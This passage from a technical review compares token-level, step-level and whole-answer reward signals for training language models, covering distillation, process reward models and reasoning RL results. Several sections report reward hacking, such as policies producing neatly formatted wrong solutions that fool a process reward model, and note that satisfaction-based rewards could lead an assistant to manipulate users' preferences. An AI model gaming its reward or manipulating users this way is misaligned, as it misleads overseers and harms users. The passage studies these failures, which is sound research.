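Accuracy on full answers was about the same as with ordinary training. The largest model could predict the preferred answer from half the text almost as well as from all of it, so much of what makes an answer preferable is visible by the halfway point. But the model could be recognising a general style that runs through the whole answer, rather than finding the words that make it preferable. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, a Llama-3.1-8B version trained on general preferences scored 23.7 out of 100. Training on mathematical solutions labelled only by their final answers raised this to 44.9.

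Nikulkov then used the new reward model in PPO, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro compared the results with those of ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the new version on 33.7% and the ordinary one on 34.3%, and called the rest a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. The policy still received one score at the end of each answer, and the new model only replaced or initialised the value model, so this result is not evidence against finer rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, as in these runs, a token's advantage is the final score minus the expected score just before that token. Better estimates of the expected score make the advantage less noisy but don't change its average.

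The main benefit was that using one frozen network as both reward model and value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The version in the Gemini comparison, which trained a small adapter for the value model, saved as much memory but no time.

### Unhelpful words and unhelpful turns

The change in expected score is $Q - V$ from the first section, provided that the expectation is computed with the current policy writing the rest of the answer. It distinguishes two meanings of "unhelpful" as applied to a token.

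Some tokens are unhelpful in themselves, such as those in a misspelled word or a repeated sentence, and removing them improves the answer. Other tokens are fine in themselves but lead to a worse answer, like "by" in the earlier "profits rose by" example. If a user asks for a short explanation in plain prose and the model begins with "1.", the expected score drops at that token because a long list will probably follow.

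This second definition does not require the quality to be local. $R$ can measure tone, completeness or overall usefulness, and every token still has a well-defined effect on its expected value. This holds even for omissions. If an answer about a medicine leaves out an important warning, no word in it is at fault. The model could still add the warning until the answer ends, so the expected value drops at the token that ends it. Nikulkov found that scores often jump at this token, and gives the same explanation.

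This weakens the claim that global qualities need global losses. Someone still has to judge the finished answer as a whole, since helpfulness may depend on all of it. But training can give different tokens different credit for that judgement without changing the goal. Whether finer credit helps in practice depends on how well anyone can estimate the expected score.

Those estimates change as training changes the model, because how much beginning with "1." lowers the estimate depends on what the model tends to write next. Nikulkov's running scores were also correlated with the gap between the final score and the running score. A true expectation would not be correlated with that gap, so the scoring model was not using all the information in the text.

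### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation gets a signal for each token from a second language model instead of a reward model. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer. A stronger teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training then minimises the divergence between the two models at every position:

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid s_t)}$$

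Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student chose and gives it the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. This advantage has the same form as the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the switch as potentially a one-line change to existing code.

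One of its examples shows how these grades differ from error labels. A question asks how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as arithmetic. The teacher's largest penalties fall on the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer is wrong but gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from what came before. $Q - V$ would assign penalties in roughly the same way. A teacher can do this without estimating any scores because training has already shaped its probabilities. A teacher trained on whole-answer rewards will tend to give low probability to words that lead to bad answers, much as DPO's implicit token reward includes the value still to come.

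On-policy distillation takes little compute. According to figures Thinking Machines Lab cites from the Qwen3 technical report, it reached 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning from the same kind of starting point reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. The comparison excludes the compute used to produce the teacher.

Developers now widely use this method to combine several specialised models into one. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites recent reports from DeepSeek and NVIDIA as examples. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the method with five teachers, partly because older ways of merging models often improved one skill at the expense of another. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers of 250B parameters each, and a training objective based entirely on their full probability distributions.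 The seven teachers in *Motif 3* (2026) score only the tokens that the student chose.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is the closest case to this section's question. One of its two teachers specialises in helpfulness, safety and conversation, and the student learns from it through the same token-by-token divergence that transfers skill at reasoning and using tools. The student therefore learns helpfulness, supposedly a quality of the whole answer, entirely through token-level credit.

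### Token-level and whole-answer distillation

The divergence between two models over whole answers is exactly the expected sum of their divergences at each token, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. It might therefore seem that token-level and whole-answer distillation are the same. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that their usual gradients differ. Write $\ell_t = \log(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t))$ for the student's excess log-probability at token $t$. The two gradient estimates are

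$$g_{\text{token}} = \sum_t \ell_t\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad g_{\text{answer}} = \sum_t \Big(\sum_{t' \ge t} \ell_{t'}\Big)\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The second formula also attributes to each token every later disagreement between student and teacher. The first formula leaves out these later disagreements, so it is a biased estimate of the whole-answer gradient, but its worst-case variance grows with the square of the answer's length $T$ rather than the fourth power. At 1,000 tokens, $T^4$ is a million times $T^2$. Both growth rates are upper bounds, and the whole-answer formula includes no value model to reduce its noise. In a toy experiment with a policy of about 4,000 parameters, counting more of the later disagreements made the gradients noisier, and when all of them were counted, the policy often drifted away from its target. Thinking Machines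 Lab found no practical benefit from counting future tokens.

The bias would disappear if the student could copy the teacher perfectly, since both objectives reach zero at that point. In practice, Fu and colleagues found three ways in which the cheaper version, which scores only the chosen token, goes wrong:

- Most chosen tokens get a negative advantage, so the positive signal comes from a small number of tokens, many of them filler words.
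- The teacher's grades become unreliable after text that it would never have written itself. When a student fell into a loop of repeated words, the teacher also predicted the next repetition and so failed to penalise it.
- The two models may split the same text into different tokens. The teacher then gives a low probability to a correct piece of text because it would have divided it elsewhere.

The second problem limits how much token-level grades can improve helpfulness. Thinking Machines Lab calls the divergence "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. But once an answer is useless, the teacher can still assign a high probability to its next word. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's predictions at that point as split between continuing the mistake and correcting it, and shows that this divergence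 gives more weight to continuing.

Fu and colleagues' remedy compares the two models on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the average score on five mathematics tests rose from 28.2 before training to 36.4 with the version that uses less compute and 41.7 with the remedy, compared with 56.0 for the teacher. Ignoring the tokens that the two models split differently raised the score of the version that uses less compute to 40.7, so most of the remedy's advantage over it on these tests may come from fixing the third problem.

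The direction of the divergence matters for open-ended requests, which usually have many good answers. This direction penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but hardly at all for never writing some of what the teacher would. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) finds that students lose some of the teacher's variety as a result. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons on mathematics in which this direction scored 2.45 points higher on average than the opposite direction, though one setting also produced much longer answers.

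Neither Fu and colleagues nor Thinking Machines Lab compared a teacher's token grades with a whole-answer reward on a test of helpfulness. Thinking Machines Lab suggests adding whole-answer rewards to the teacher's grades could have advantages. Such a reward could penalise a repetitive answer even when the teacher would have predicted each repetition. *Motif 3* and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describe distillation without a whole-answer reward.

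## Grading reasoning steps or only the final answer

A program can easily check the final number in a solution to a mathematics problem, but it can't check whether an answer is helpful. The steps leading to that number can also be right or wrong, so researchers have studied the choice between coarse and fine signals more in mathematics than anywhere else. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, while process supervision grades each step. Both terms describe what is graded, not how training assigns credit to the parts of a solution.

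### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared grading reasoning steps with grading only the final answer, using GSM8K and a 70B-parameter model from DeepMind. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems that end in the wrong number, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions still contain a wrong step. To measure trace error, people checked 200 solutions per model.

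Their most outcome-based method had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned it on those that reached the right final answer, and repeated the process. Their most process-based method fine-tuned the model on the human-written solutions in the dataset. They also trained two reward models. After each step, one predicted whether the solution would reach the right final answer, and the other predicted whether the steps so far were right. The second was trained on 9,856 step labels derived from people's marks on 1,560 solutions. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

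| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
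| Human solutions, then process reward model | process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers alone produced correct answers almost as often as training on reasoning steps, but the reasoning was clearly worse. In one solution, the final answer is correct even though a man called Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". The rates of trace errors, or mistakes in the reasoning, are approximate because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

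The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but surprisingly, it agreed more often with the human step labels (85% of steps) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer, so it learned to judge steps from final-answer labels alone. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

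Much of the improvement in the table comes from choosing among 96 solutions. When the model wrote only one solution, using the most probable token each time, final-answer error was 41.1% after fine-tuning on human solutions. Further training lowered it to 35.0% with final answers, 34.4% with the process reward model and 31.2% with the outcome reward model. Step grades were therefore a slightly worse training signal than the outcome model's scores. The two methods also searched differently, since the process model picked the best of 96 candidates at every step and the outcome model picked the best of 96 complete solutions.

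Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for process supervision. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for a later change in users' preferences. Ignoring later effects therefore removes an incentive to manipulate people, although it was a defect in the earlier "profits rose by" example.

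### Step labels for choosing solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. The process reward model trained on these labels scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem gave the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, accuracy was 72.9% with the process model, 63.8% with an outcome model and 61.3% with a majority vote.

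Those two reward models learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, better-controlled experiment. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, using their large process model to label mistakes. Some models learned the location of the first mistake, some only whether there was any mistake, and some whether the final answer was right. The models that learned the location did best at every dataset size. Because the same large model labeled mistakes for the first two groups, the location of the mistake must have been useful in itself.

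However, the experiment tested only how well models learn to judge solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on any of these rewards. A model that judges finished solutions well can still be a bad source of rewards, because reinforcement learning pushes the writing model toward text that the judging model scores too highly.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

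*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with GRPO. At first, rules checked only the final answer and the format, and no one graded the reasoning steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The developers had also tried process reward models, and they give three reasons for abandoning them:

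- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

They still found such models good for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. They publish no scores for the failed attempts and say the failures don't prove that the approach can't work.

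The third reason applies to any learned reward, coarse or fine. The developers also refused to use neural reward models to grade whole solutions in reasoning tasks. They had no rule for grading helpfulness, so they used a reward model for it, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. Their success is therefore stronger evidence for rewards that are hard to cheat than for coarse rewards.

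### Working out step rewards from totals

If step labels are so expensive, how much does a learner lose without them? Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study this mathematically. Let a solution have $H$ steps, where $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$ and $a_h$ is the step taken. The total reward is the sum of the step rewards:

$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

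Process supervision gives the learner every term of the sum, while outcome supervision gives only the total, $R$. With outcome supervision, the learner can try to recover the terms by finding a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums best match the observed totals. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the total, which is possible if the items appear in enough different combinations.

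Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward according to $\hat r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of solutions in the data and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes some step in some situation to how often the policy that produced the data did so.

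Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the solution length $H$. Those factors can be large in practice. To keep the bound constant, the number of examples $n$ has to grow as $H^3$, so solutions ten times as long could need a thousand times as many examples. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be much lower.

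The theorem assumes that the true step reward is among the candidates, that the solutions are independent samples from one fixed policy, and that $C$ is not too large. The last assumption is hard to meet for language models. The main technical advance is that $C$ compares single steps, whereas a simpler argument would compare whole solutions and could give an exponentially larger ratio. But if the situation includes all the text so far, the final situation and step together identify the whole solution, so the two ratios are equal. The advance therefore helps only when different texts can count as the same situation.

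The theorem also compares two views of the same reward, with step rewards that add up to the outcome, as in the toxicity experiment. A human grader who marks down a correct answer for bad reasoning adds information that no amount of outcome data will recover. The result is about how much data a learner needs in principle, and it does not guarantee that GRPO will use that data well. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from such limits of the algorithms.

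Jia and colleagues also show how to define a good step reward when people haven't provided one. They prove that training on each step's advantage under any policy leads to an optimal policy. For text, this is the potential-based shaping described earlier, where the potential is the chosen policy's expected reward from that point on. The guarantee fails if the potential before the step isn't subtracted, because a solution can then earn credit repeatedly for the same promising position.

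### Checking facts inside the reasoning

A correct final answer may rest on invented facts, so the choice of what to grade also matters for hallucination. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared twelve models with and without training for long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of the questions truthfully in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while DeepSeek-V3, the model family it came from, scored 53.0%. On HaluEval's questions, which ask a model to tell a correct answer from a hallucinated one, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Li and Ng read 200 of the questions that only DeepSeek-V3 got right and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps.

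The study attributes hallucination to outcome-only rewards, but its comparison can't establish that. DeepSeek-R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning and preference rewards. Four of the six reasoning models in the study were trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text, without reinforcement learning. One of these four scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. Something other than hallucination, perhaps the format of its answers, must therefore account for many of its failures.

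Their remedy is FSPO, which appeared in the BALTO experiments as a baseline. A small checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and gives it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole answer is 1 for a correct final answer (0 for a wrong one) plus the average of the sentence scores. GRPO turns this reward into an advantage $A$, and FSPO then changes the sign for some sentences. For two answers with advantages of +0.8 and −0.8, the tokens receive:

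| Sentence | In the better answer | In the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Neutral | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Contradicted | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Training thus makes a true sentence in a bad answer more likely and a false sentence in a good answer less likely. The size of the update still depends on the reward for the whole answer. If that reward equals the group average, $A$ is zero, and training does not penalize even a blatant falsehood in the answer. Li and Ng state that a supported or contradicted sentence always produces a gradient, but under their formula this is not true when $A$ is zero.

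The training data were 2,000 factual questions with passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. With FSPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the 500-problem MATH test. These gains are measured against the model before training, so they are weak evidence about the effect of granularity. The more relevant comparison is between three versions: GRPO with final answers only, GRPO with the sentence scores added to the reward but uniform credit, and full FSPO. The second and third use the same judgements, so the difference between them comes from changing the signs. FSPO stayed ahead of both GRPO versions on HaluEval and MATH throughout training.

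That is good evidence for finer credit, but it covers only one model, and Li and Ng report it only as training curves. HaluEval also tests whether a model can recognise a hallucination, not whether it avoids writing one. In the BALTO experiments, FSPO was often less faithful than GRPO with uniform credit.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a later step-level method that beat both FSPO and plain GRPO on small reasoning models. On Qwen3-1.7B, its outputs were also about an eighth as long as GRPO's, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer sentences that could contain errors.

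### What reasoning models learn from in 2026

Rewarding final answers that a program can check is now the standard way to train reasoning models, according to *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Apart from the teachers' token grades described earlier, much of the recent work on finer credit keeps this reward and changes only how it is divided among the tokens of a solution. *CreditFilter* (2026), for example, multiplies the shared advantage by a weight for each token, which is close to zero where the model had no real alternative to that token. The weights are never negative, so the final answer still determines whether a token's probability goes up or down, whereas in FSPO and BALTO a local judgement determines this.

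*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that such methods usually estimate a token's importance from the model's own uncertainty or attention, with no outside check. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes random token weights as a control, which is a sensible precaution.

Finer credit sometimes speeds up training without raising accuracy. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) describes token weights that let a model learn from one solution per problem, whereas GRPO used eight. Qwen3-8B trained 1.21 times as fast as with GRPO on mathematics and 2.30 times as fast on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Its accuracy was higher than GRPO's on mathematics but lower on programming and ALFWorld.

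Some researchers think the token is too small a unit for grading reasoning. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) gives a statistical argument. Suppose a 20-token step raises the chance of success, and each token contributes a twentieth of the effect. Detecting an effect 20 times smaller takes $20^2 = 400$ times as many sampled solutions, and there are 20 times as many tokens as steps to test, so testing every token takes 8,000 times as many sampled solutions in total. The argument fails when one or two tokens are decisive, such as a wrong figure in a summary. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model mark where each of its own thoughts begins and ends, which partly answers DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define.

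Grading the reasoning can help even when every token in a response receives the same credit. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5B-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO. Rewarding the share of steps that matched a reference solution gave 63.7% accuracy, against 53.8% for rewarding the final answer. They say in their abstract that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but on the 45 solutions they examined, the share with valid reasoning was 22% for step rewards and 40% for final-answer rewards. With larger models, *PRIME* (2026) reports that requiring consistent reasoning as well as a correct answer raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8B model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14B model.

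### One step-level judge, used in two ways

The best controlled comparison of credit in reasoning comes from Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*. Before training, every solution that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct sampled was wrong on 45.6% of the MATH problems, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. A process reward model can still rank the wrong solutions, and they used the same one in two ways. One version multiplied a solution's step scores into a single reward for all its tokens. The other gave the tokens in step $j$ of solution $i$ the advantage

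$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group.

They ran each version with and without a gate. With the gate, training uses the final answers when the group contains both right and wrong solutions, and the step scores only when every solution is wrong. The table gives accuracy for the 1.5B model. AMC is another school competition, and the last column is the simple average of six mathematics tests.

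| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final answers | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, final answers | 71.8 | 44.4 | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| Step scores, whole-solution credit | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Step scores, step-level credit | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Gate, whole-solution credit | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| Gate, step-level credit | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

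Without the gate, step-level credit prevented most of a collapse, but training on final answers alone was still better than either version. With the gate, the advantage of step-level credit shrank to about one point. On AMC, where the scores are consistent with an 83-problem test, the advantage was two problems. Dr. GRPO, which removes the biases caused by GRPO's two divisions and uses no step scores, was only 1.2 points behind the best version and beat it on MATH-500. So a reliable check on the final answer mattered much more than how finely training assigned credit.

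Even here, the two versions differ in more than how they assign credit, because one multiplies the step scores and the other adds them. Adding can favour earlier steps over equally good later ones. If every solution in a group has ten steps that each score 0.9, the first step gets an advantage of +1.57 and the last gets −1.57. The earlier DeepSeek method also sums step rewards, but avoids most of this bias by normalising them first. Still, when Agrawal and colleagues used each step's own score instead of the sum, the gated average fell to 25.3.

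The experiment also supports DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, whole-solution credit raised the process model's score to 0.51, compared with 0.20 for Agrawal and colleagues' full method, but both methods solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The hacked solutions were neatly numbered but wrong. A second process model, not used in training, reversed the ranking, with scores of 0.03 for whole-solution credit and 0.14 for the full method. At 7B, though, whole-solution credit without the gate averaged only about a point less than GRPO, so the collapse may be partly a problem of small models.

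*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Amazon, takes a similar precaution. It compares step scores only among solutions with the same outcome, so a fluent wrong solution can't gain by outscoring a clumsy correct one.

Outside mathematics, steps are often harder to grade. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives the example of a web search, whose value depends on what it returns. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent on HotpotQA, a dataset that lists the evidence needed for each question. Rewarding the agent only for finding that evidence raised its accuracy only slightly, from 46.8% without training to 47.3%. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to 57.7%, and rewarding both raised it to 61.4%.
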